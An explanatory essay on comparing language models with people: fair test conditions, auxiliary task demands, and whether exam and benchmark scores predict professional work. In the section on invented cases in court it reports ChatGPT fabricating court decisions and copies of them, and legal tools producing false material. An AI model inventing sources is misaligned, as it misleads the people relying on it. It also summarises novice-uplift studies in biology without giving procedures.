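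Even if models and people missed the same questions, that would not be enough for a keystone, because they could get the same question wrong for different reasons. Their wrong answers are better evidence of those reasons. A pupil who writes 2/5 for ½ + ⅓ has shown that she added the numerators and added the denominators, and a model that writes 2/5 has probably followed the same rule. If models and people who miss a question usually gave the same wrong answer, exams written to catch human mistakes would also catch many of the models' mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues could test this by giving their tasks to people and comparing people's wrong answers with the models' one by one.

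## Performance, competence and fair test conditions

A pupil who knows how to add fractions may still get a question wrong by misreading it, running out of time or writing the answer in the wrong box. Teachers can allow for this because they know what usually goes wrong in an exam. Researchers know much less about which features of a test make a language model fail at something it can do, so they often disagree about whether a low score shows that the model lacks an ability.

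### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her actual use of it. Someone who says "The key to the cabinets are on the table" usually knows the rule she has broken, but slipped because the plural "cabinets" comes just before the verb. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines, using "competence" for the internal knowledge behind a capacity and "performance" for the behaviour we can observe.

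*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) defines performance and competence without presupposing a human mind, because it is unclear whether a language model has knowledge in the human sense. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair conditions. Conditions are fair if nothing unrelated to the ability interferes with it and the system can't succeed by luck, such as when the right answers happen to be very common words.

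Good performance and competence can each occur without the other. A pupil who copies from her neighbour performs well without competence, and so does a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers. A pupil who knows the subject can still perform badly if she panics.

Failing a test is weaker evidence of incompetence when competent test-takers often fail it too. Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil has a 50% chance of understanding a topic. Pupils who understand it fail the test 10% of the time, and the others fail it 90% of the time. If the pupil fails, the chance that she understands it drops to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90), or 10%. But if a confusing answer format makes pupils who understand the topic fail 60% of the time, the chance drops only to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.90), or 40%.

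The confusing format is an auxiliary demand, something a task requires besides the ability it is meant to test. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for overlooking the possibility that such a demand caused a model's failure. Researchers can make this mistake by giving models less help than people, or by including a step that is trivial for people but hard for models.

Millière and Rathkopf also say that researchers draw conclusions about people's competence from both success and failure, but about models' competence only from failure. This is truer of some sceptical academics than of the field as a whole, since developers who announce "human-level" scores routinely infer ability from success.

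### Verbs inside nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one clause sits inside another. "Keys" goes with "are", and "man" goes with "holds", so a reader must remember "keys" while matching "man" with "holds". Many linguists consider this kind of nesting a hallmark of human language.

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) compared 61 psychology students in Milan with an Italian recurrent network, an older type of language model. The network was scored on whether it gave the correct form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong one. The students saw each sentence one word at a time, at two words a second, and had to report errors. The hardest case was the inner verb ("holds" in the example) when the two subjects differed in number and extra words separated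 the inner subject from its verb. In that case the network did worse than chance, and the students did only marginally better than chance (p = 0.028).

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) then tested four versions of GPT-2 on English sentences. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb of short nested sentences. When the sentences had three more words, such as "near the cabinet", the models fell below chance in one condition, where a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns. This study tested no people, and the "humans" in its title are the Italian students.

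The students also had a good deal of help, while the models got no examples and no feedback. Each of the students' two sessions began with 40 practice sentences, which covered all the sentence types in the test but used different words. After every answer, the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad...").

Andrew Lampinen therefore gave a newer model, Chinchilla, several example sentences before each test sentence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reports that Chinchilla then did better than the students even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that, despite their practice, the students seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure.

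| Test-taker | Preparation | Result on the hardest inner verbs |
|---|---|---|
| 61 students (Italian) | 40 practice sentences per session, feedback after every answer | just above chance |
| Recurrent network (Italian) | none | below chance |
| Four GPT-2 models (English) | none | below chance in one condition |
| Chinchilla | several examples before each sentence | better than the students |

The examples may have taught Chinchilla something instead of revealing what it could already do. But practice may have taught the students something too, so this is no reason to rank people ahead. Chinchilla is also much larger than GPT-2, which could explain part of the improvement. According to Millière, the even larger GPT-3 also did no better than chance in this condition without examples, so size is unlikely to explain all of it.

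Even with matched preparation, the scores aren't fully comparable. The students' error rate is the share of wrong verbs they failed to report. A student who calls a sentence correct whenever she is unsure will miss most of the errors in difficult sentences, even if she would choose the right verb when offered both forms. The networks always had both forms to choose from. The results therefore don't show that people handle nesting better than transformers, and the experiments differ too much to show the reverse with much confidence.

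### Asking about grammar or measuring probabilities

In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three models from the GPT-3 family whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models did better than chance but much worse than people. They answered yes too often and changed their answers when asked again.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests more than grammar. A model also has to know what "grammatically correct" means, and plenty of people speak their language well without being able to explain its rules. Hu and colleagues measured probabilities instead. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence:

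P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

For each sentence, they wrote a second one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, such as "Every child have studied" for "Every child has studied". A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. By this measure, the models were perfect or nearly perfect on every construction except nested clauses, on which people had scored only 47.1%.

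*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) describes the extra demands a direct question places on a model. In one version, the model sees two numbered sentences and must reply with the number of the better one. It has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and link its preference to a digit. If testers present every pair in both orders, a model that always replies "1" scores 50%, however much it knows about grammar. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule.

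If the extra steps are a real obstacle, they should hinder weak models most, just as complicated instructions do with young children. Hu and Frank (2024) tested this in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, using 13 models with between one and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They compared an easier and a harder way of testing the same ability in grammar, word prediction, analogies and trick questions.

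They measured most of the gaps in log-odds instead of percentage points. Suppose a small model scores 80% on the easier form and 60% on the harder one, a gap of 20 points. A large model that scores 95% on the easier form and loses the same amount in log-odds would score about 88% on the harder one, a gap of seven points. The gap in points would shrink even if the extra demand affected both models equally.

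The gap generally shrank as models got larger. This effect was statistically significant in every area except the trick questions, though only narrowly for grammar (p = 0.046). One family of models, Pythia, showed little change with size. Hu and Frank also followed a single model through its training and found that its abilities showed up earlier on the easier tests. A developer who used only the harder tests could conclude that an ability appears suddenly at a certain size, even though smaller models already had some of it.

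The trick questions show, though, that an easier test is not always better. In one of them, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people say $3. In the easier form, a model passed if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. The small models did so by a slight margin, but they gave strange answers higher probabilities than either. They could therefore pass without working out the price, because the test compared only two answers.

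### Which grammar test is fair

Hu and colleagues also found that the original study had given people and models different instructions. People pressed one of two keys, while models could reply as they liked. When four models were given the same instructions as people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people. But two older models from the original study still scored near chance, including one that no longer favoured "yes".

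Millière reports that Leivada, Dentella and colleagues consider the probability test unfair to people, because people judged one sentence at a time while each model had the advantage of a matched pair, and because nobody can measure the probabilities in a person's head. They also regard grammaticality as absolute, meaning that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, so judging it shouldn't require comparing it with another sentence.

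Matched pairs make a large difference. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 9B on Dutch sentences. The correct sentence had the higher probability in 86% of matched pairs, but in only 63% of comparisons between any correct sentence and any incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. A sentence's probability also depends on its words and topic. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is wrong but ordinary, whereas a correct sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole is unusual. No probability cut-off could therefore reliably separate correct sentences from incorrect ones.

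Which test is fair depends on the claim. A publisher who wants a model to check manuscripts needs it to judge single sentences and report the result, so answering questions about grammar is part of the job. A linguist who wants to know whether a network can learn verb agreement from text alone has good reason to use matched pairs, because they remove the effects of topic and vocabulary. For the linguist, answering questions about grammar is an auxiliary demand.

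Researchers may also be unable to measure a model's word probabilities directly. In 2023 OpenAI stopped giving users of one of its GPT-3.5 models the probabilities of arbitrary words. Hu and Levy warn that outsiders lose a valuable method when they can see only a model's replies.

### Letter strings in an unfamiliar alphabet

A third dispute concerns analogy puzzles. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become? The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that language models could match or beat the average person on new puzzles, including some of this kind.

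Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models similar puzzles with the alphabet in a different order. Suppose the new alphabet begins H, C, T, A, M, R. If HCT becomes HCM, the last letter has moved two places, from T past A to M, so CTA should become CTR. The models did worse with altered alphabets, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

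Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered puzzles also require counting. A person looking at the new alphabet can find A and move a finger two places to the right. Millière and Rathkopf accept that the models of the time could not count positions reliably without tools such as code execution, and they treat counting as an auxiliary demand that could explain the lower scores.

The reply is plausible but not conclusive. The ordinary puzzles also require moving two places, and a model may have managed that only because it had seen the ordinary alphabet so often. In that case, the altered alphabet revealed a weakness that didn't show up in the first test.

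Researchers could test the counting separately by asking, for example, which letter comes two places after A in the new alphabet. Suppose a model solves 95% of the ordinary puzzles and 65% of the altered ones. If it gets 70% of the counting questions right, and mistakes in counting and analogy are independent, we would expect it to solve 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%, of the altered puzzles. Counting would then explain nearly the whole drop. If it gets 98% of the counting questions right, we would expect about 93%, and most of the drop would need another explanation.

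### Limits on computation and interference inside a model

Counting and answering questions about grammar are extra tasks. Millière and Rathkopf describe two other kinds of auxiliary factor that can lower a score even when the task contains nothing irrelevant.

A language model's score depends partly on how much it can compute before it answers. A transformer that must answer at once can do only a limited number of steps, and theorists have shown that it therefore can't solve many problems that require a long sequence of steps. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model compute more, much as pen and paper help someone with long division. Developers of reasoning models can set a token budget, which limits how much the model writes before answering, and larger budgets raise scores on difficult mathematics and science questions.

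Millière and Rathkopf demonstrated the effect with an experimental model that repeats its internal computation an adjustable number of times without generating intermediate text. In one test sentence, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

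A failure on a small budget doesn't show that a model would fail on a larger one. But a claim about competence needs a limit on the budget. With unlimited attempts, a program that tries every combination can open any four-digit lock, but this doesn't show that it knew the code. Testers can avoid this problem by stating the budget and showing how the score changes as the budget grows.

The other factor is interference, in which one process inside a network disrupts another. The best evidence comes from small transformers that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. During training, such a network can develop a general method while it still stores memorised answers to particular sums. These answers worsen its results on new sums until later training removes them.

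A critic could reply that an ability so easily disrupted is a weak one. Millière and Rathkopf answer that researchers can isolate the general method from the process that disrupts it. This is a good reason to say the network contains a correct method, but a weaker reason to call the test unfair. Testers can reword a question or raise a token budget, but they can't remove the interference without changing the network itself, so a customer who buys the network also gets the interference.

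### Identical conditions or equally suitable ones

The simplest rule is to give people and models exactly the same test. Anyone can check whether testers followed it, and it prevents them from improving the prompt until their favoured side wins. The rule is hard to dispute when the claim is about scores. Leivada, Dentella and colleagues rely on it when they object to comparing people's judgements with models' probabilities.

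But people and models given the same text aren't in the same situation. The students in Milan had received an explanation of the procedure, knew they were in an experiment and had spent their lives speaking Italian with other people. They also had bodies that could tire. They judged 540 sentences in two sessions of about 45 minutes, and the researchers suspect that lapses of attention caused some errors even on easy sentences. A model doesn't get tired, but it may receive only a sentence, with nothing to indicate that the task is about verbs.

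The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one of five right. Comparing that figure with people's first attempts would be misleading unless the model, or a program that checks its work, can identify the right answer. An hour of human thought also has no obvious equivalent in tokens, so testers can match the cost or the waiting time but not the amount of thinking.

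When a model uses tools, we have to decide what counts as the test-taker. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an AI agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that writes its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its progress. In the earlier ARC-AGI-3 example, changing the harness raised one model's score from 70.3% to 100%. Anyone reporting a score should therefore state whether it belongs to the model or to the whole agent, just as they should state whether people had calculators.

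Psychologists who compare animal species have long faced this problem. In the mirror test, researchers put a mark on an animal's body and see whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal that recognises itself may still fail because it doesn't care about the mark. Using the same mirror and mark for every species therefore doesn't make the test equally suitable for all of them. Researchers who aim for "species-fair" comparisons look for a version of the test that gives each species a reasonable chance to show the ability.

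Psychologists also adapt tests for young children. Hu and Frank cite evidence that babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. If researchers required both babies and adults to answer aloud, they would wrongly conclude that the babies understood no words.

Equally suitable conditions are therefore the better aim for claims about ability, but they leave testers more room to favour one side. A model that only guesses on a test of 20 two-choice questions has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. If testers try 20 prompts, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 15 is about 34%. They can guard against this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. They should also put similar effort into instructions and practice for people, since a carefully prepared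 model could otherwise beat people who had barely understood the task.

### Telling a hidden ability from a missing one

If a model's defenders can blame every failure on the test conditions, no result will count against the claim that the model is competent. In the earlier calculation, this means assuming that competent test-takers fail as often as incompetent ones. If both groups fail 90% of the time, a pupil who had a 50% chance of understanding the topic before the test still has a 50% chance after failing it. Critics can make the opposite mistake by attributing every success to memorisation or a shortcut.

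Anyone who attributes a low score to the test conditions should therefore name the obstacle and predict what will happen without it. If counting is the problem in the altered alphabet, a tool that only counts should bring the score back up, and puzzles that need no counting should be no harder in unfamiliar symbols than in letters. If neither prediction holds, the explanation has failed, and its defenders shouldn't simply propose another obstacle. The help also must not supply the ability being tested, as a worked solution to a nearly identical puzzle might. A tool that finds a letter's position still leaves the model to work out the analogy.

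Evidence from inside the model can also help, because it doesn't depend on how the model answers. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 ordinary English sentences and made a faulty copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a probe, a simple program that used the model's internal activity to tell the originals from the faulty copies. The probe also worked on Dutch. It ranked a random correct sentence above a random incorrect one 73% of the time, compared with 63% for the probability the model assigned to each sentence. The probe was worse than probability at telling plausible events from implausible ones, which suggests that it was detecting grammar and not just whether a sentence made sense.

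Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found similar evidence in 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They averaged each model's internal activity over correct sentences and over incorrect ones, and used the difference between the averages to classify new sentences. The method worked across many kinds of grammatical error. As a check, they applied it to the word just before the error, where there was not yet an error to detect, and it did no better than chance.

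These results weaken the argument that models have no grammatical distinction beyond probability, although 73% is far from a reliable judgement. But they don't show that the models use the distinction, because, as Millière explains, a probe may find information that has no effect on what a model writes. To check, researchers can remove or change the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The model's method may differ from the human one, and Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to deny that a model has an ability for that reason alone.

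The Italian experiment included such a test. Before comparing the network with the students, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues switched off its internal units to see which ones carried a subject's grammatical number to a distant verb. In 20 networks of this type, switching off fewer than four of 1,300 units reduced accuracy to chance when a singular noun stood between a plural subject and its verb. They therefore predicted that once these units held the number of the outer subject, the network would have no reliable way to store the number of the inner one. The network failed as predicted, which is good evidence that it lacked a mechanism for such sentences rather than just clear instructions. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues had no comparable account of how GPT-2 works, so its failure was much weaker evidence that it lacked the ability.

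## From exam scores to professional work

The bar exam, which people in most US states must pass before practising law, tests only part of a lawyer's job. It doesn't require candidates to interview a client or keep track of a case for two years, because people who pass can usually do these things or learn to in their first years at work. The work claim extends this expectation to models.

### What a licence exam predicts

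Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as the quality of someone's work. A score can predict abilities that the test doesn't measure. Suppose a job requires legal reasoning and keeping a long case organized, but the exam tests only legal reasoning. If 95% of the law graduates who pass can also keep a case organized, a separate test of that skill would fail only 5% of them, so examiners can reasonably skip it to save money.

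Among language models, the share could be any size. GPT-5, for example, excelled at mathematics but could not store new memories. A model like that might reason well about a contract but be unable to follow a case from month to month without outside help.

A lawyer's licence also depends on more than the exam. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) explain in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* that a typical candidate has at least seven years of higher education, including law school, and that many states add requirements such as a test of professional ethics. A model has only the exam score. By Sühr and colleagues' argument, calibrating an exam on people doesn't show what a model's score predicts, so researchers have to compare models' scores with the work those models do.

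### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam takes 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the rest from six essays and two practical tasks, such as writing a legal memo. Most states that use it require 270 points to pass.

Katz and colleagues gave the exam to GPT-4 around the time of its release in March 2023. The model got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 68% for the average person and 49.2% for ChatGPT. It scored far higher than people in contracts (88.1% to 70%) but lower in torts, the law of civil wrongs (64.9% to 71%). Its essays and practical tasks averaged 4.2 out of 6. Its total was about 297 points (298 in OpenAI's report), a clear pass. OpenAI also checked the questions and found no sign that they had been in the training data.

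*GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Daniel Katz's university, Illinois Tech, announced that AI could now do "complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". This is a claim about professional work, but the only evidence the release gave was the exam result. OpenAI said that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% of test-takers, and newspapers repeated the figure.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the 90th percentile had come from. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI's report gave no source for this one. The closest match was a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups:

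| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For the last two rows, Martínez assumed that the scores of first-time candidates follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6. On that curve, 62% of candidates score below GPT-4, and 31% score below 270 and fail. Of every 100 candidates, 69 therefore pass, and GPT-4 beats 31 of those 69, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is the figure for a score of 300.)

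The essay scores are less certain than the rest. Official graders train for the task, use a detailed marking guide and don't know whose essay they are reading. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's answers with sample "good" answers from Maryland, which have no published scores. They also gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, who gave scores that matched or exceeded the team's own, but those lawyers apparently had no official guide either. If the true essay score was nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall below the 5th percentile of candidates who passed on that half of the exam.

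The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Both sides can agree that the model passed, because the essay scores would have to be badly wrong to erase its 28-point margin. Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice test and got almost the same result, 75.6%. The February group is the hardest to defend as representative of "test-takers", because most of its members had failed before.

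Correcting the percentile doesn't settle whether GPT-4 can do a lawyer's work. If the exam predicted models' work as well as it predicts people's, even the 45th percentile would mean that GPT-4 was about as good as an ordinary new lawyer. Martínez gives separate reasons to doubt that the exam predicts models' work this well. It covers general principles instead of the law of any particular state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. Candidates also gain little by scoring far above the pass mark, so a high percentile partly means beating people who had little reason to study further. The essays are closer to a lawyer's daily work, and GPT-4 did much worse on them.

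### Invented cases in court

On 22 June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also made up.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The database's count reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company blog, 2,184 on 10 October. It therefore grew by about five cases a day between those two dates.

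These figures show that the problem is common enough to burden courts, but they don't measure how often models invent cases, because nobody counts the filings in which a lawyer used a model and every citation was real. The increase could come from wider use of AI or from judges and opponents checking more carefully, even if the models have improved. Some of the people in the database had no lawyer, so their mistakes are weak evidence about professional use.

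Experiments can measure an error rate because researchers know how many questions they asked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools gave false or invented material 17% to 33% of the time. These tools look up documents before they answer, so access to real sources did not prevent these errors.

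The bar exam could hardly have revealed a tendency to make up cases. Candidates work without books, and the practical tasks come with all the documents they need, so nobody has to find a real case and confirm what it says. Examiners have had little reason to test for that tendency, because people who know enough law to pass usually know when they can't remember a case.

The lawyers' conduct also mattered. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in which 14 of the 60 cases in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. The judge ruled against his client without a trial and later ordered him to pay about $38,900 in fees and costs. She wrote that the court did not oppose using AI for research and writing, but faulted him for refusing to verify the results.

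### Why a high score can precede a bad result

A model that passes the bar exam and then contributes to a disastrous brief may have failed for any of several reasons. The exam may leave out part of the job, the lawyer may have used the model badly, or the model may lack an ability that its score implied. Court records can't separate these explanations, since a single bad brief may involve all of them. But each one predicts something different in an experiment:

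| Explanation | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The test omits part of the job | The model does the tested part of real work well and fails at the rest |
| People use the model badly | The model does better alone, or with trained users, than with ordinary users |
| The model lacks an ability its score implied | The model fails at new tasks of the kind the test was meant to cover |

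The remedies differ as well. A longer exam helps with the first problem, and training users helps with the second. The third requires a better model or a person who can supply the missing ability.

### Doctors who see a model's answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 licensed physicians whose work involves skin conditions. Each answered 16 questions with a model's help. The model alone got about 86% of the eligible questions right, but the researchers included some on which its answer or its sources were wrong, and the invitation did not mention this. With the model's help, the physicians became more accurate overall but also made errors by following it.

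The model's own accuracy doesn't determine how well a doctor does with it. If *m* is the model's accuracy, the doctor's accuracy is

m × (share right after correct advice) + (1 − m) × (share right after wrong advice)

Suppose the model is right 86% of the time. A trusting doctor might be right 95% of the time after correct advice and 30% after wrong advice, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.30, or about 86%. A more sceptical doctor who is right 90% of the time after correct advice and 60% after wrong advice also averages about 86%. Yet when the model is wrong, the first doctor makes the wrong decision in 70% of cases and the second in only 40%. A hospital that compared only the averages would miss this difference, which matters a great deal if the model's errors are dangerous.

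### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether high scores on biology benchmarks carry over to laboratory work. They note that leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. They chose the models for the trial partly by how well each scored on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems.

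The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. All participants first took a four-hour course on using language models. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on five tasks, three of which formed the core set. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

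Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core set. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

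Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This benefit is much smaller than a reader might expect from a system that outscores experts, but the results don't show that the models were useless.

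All three explanations have some support here. Written tests leave out manual skill and judging by eye, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Novices may not have known what to ask or when an answer was wrong, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. In another task, the models often gave wrong technical details, which better questions might not have fixed.

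In a second experiment, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices benchmark questions instead of laboratory work. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on many of the tests they came close to or beat the experts. Novices can therefore get useful answers from these models when the task is a written question. This makes poor use of the models a less likely explanation for the whole gap, and suggests that some of it comes from what written questions don't test. However, the comparison is indirect because the two experiments had different participants and tasks.

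The trial ran in summer 2025, so it is weak evidence of what people could do with the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Judging finished work

Researchers can compare models' work with professionals' work directly, instead of asking whether an exam predicts good work. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as accountant and lawyer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's product with a professional's without being told which was which. A single comparison took more than an hour.

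The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that experts rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model equal to the professionals would score slightly above 50%. For example, two equally good professionals who tied 10% of the time would each win or tie 55% of comparisons.

Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, a clear lead over the professionals on these tasks, and stronger models have come out since. Later results can be hard to compare with this one because not all of them use human experts as judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of AI's energy use, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite instead. Three models it tried as judges agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time, but that could be because they share preferences that experts don't have. Patwardhan and colleagues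 built an automatic grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

GDPval supports claims about professional work much better than the bar exam does, because its tasks and judges come from the occupations it covers. But its instructions contain everything the worker needs, and the model gets one attempt. No task requires talking to a colleague, using a company's own software or finding out what the client wants. In a separate experiment, models did worse when the instructions gave less context. A 70.9% score is therefore evidence that a model can write a report when given full instructions, but much weaker evidence that it can do the job of the person who usually writes it.

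The score also depends on the test conditions. According to the professionals' comments, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. A general instruction to check its work, including by viewing the finished pages as images, raised the rate at which its work was preferred by five percentage points. Because a short instruction could partly correct the problem, those losses were poor evidence that GPT-5 lacked a professional skill.

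FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, is a similar test for software. It grades a model's changes to a program on whether the project's maintainer, the person who decides what goes into it, would accept them. This is stricter than checking that the program runs, because the maintainer also has to maintain the code afterwards. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison. That score isn't comparable with the 53.3% OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September, which was on the main set of the older version 1.1.

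A score of 49.1% suggests that the model's work still needs supervision. If a maintainer would reject about half of its changes, someone has to read them all. The score doesn't show that the model is worse than a programmer, since maintainers reject plenty of people's changes too.

### Measuring people and AI together

Most professionals who use a model check its work or add to it, so neither the model's score nor the professional's measures how well they do together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that researchers should measure how much better people achieve their goals with a model than without one. They object to what they call the "Replacement Paradigm", in which researchers consider a problem solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline.

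Part of their case is that a contest between a model and a person gives the model no credit for asking a good question, admitting doubt or explaining an answer so that its user can spot a mistake. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI more accurate could make a team of a person and an AI perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. The physicians' false reliance is a similar problem, and no test of the model alone could have measured it.

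The other part is economic. Developers work on what benchmarks reward, so Kulveit and colleagues expect tests that pit models against people to produce systems that replace workers, and tests of people working with models to produce systems that make workers more productive. This is harder to establish, because a company may still build a replacement if it is cheaper, whatever the benchmarks measure, and a tool that doubles each worker's output can also lead an employer to hire fewer people.

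Kulveit and colleagues also say that testing an AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk of misuse. Hong and colleagues found evidence of the opposite, since novices got less help from the models than the models' scores suggested. Testing people as they use models is useful in both situations because researchers don't have to guess whether a test of the model alone overestimates or underestimates the risk.

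Testing models with people is harder than running a benchmark. A benchmark run may take hours, while the biology trial took eight weeks and 153 people. People also differ in skill and motivation, which makes results noisier. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose three levels of testing. Developers would test every model alone, use simulated users to improve how it works with people, and bring in real participants when a system is close to release. The simulated users are the weakest part of the plan because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, they probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real people.

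Working together can pay off even when the model loses most comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model first and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. If she needs *H* hours for the task and *R* hours to check the model's work, and a share *w* of that work is acceptable, her average time is

T = R + (1 − w) × H

This ignores the time the model takes. With a seven-hour task, one hour of checking and an acceptance rate of 47.6%, she needs 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours, and saves a third of her time. If checking takes three and a half hours, she needs about 7.2 hours and would finish sooner without the model. The formula also assumes that she recognises bad work. The physicians sometimes didn't, and the lawyers who cited invented cases never checked whether the cases were real.

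Models still need to be tested alone, even when team results are available. Many companies now run agents for hours without supervision, and for that they need to know how reliable the model is on its own. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and give self-driving cars as an example of a system that needs thorough testing alone.

### Where high scores carried over

Mathematics is the clearest case of a high score that did predict real work. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. At the same time, OpenAI announced two new results on the gaps between prime numbers, and the model had already helped solve problems that had been open for years. Solving a hard benchmark problem and proving a new theorem are much more alike than answering a bar exam question and representing a client. A mathematician can also check a proof without knowing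 how the model found it. The benchmark doesn't test choosing which problems to work on, but people can do that for the model.

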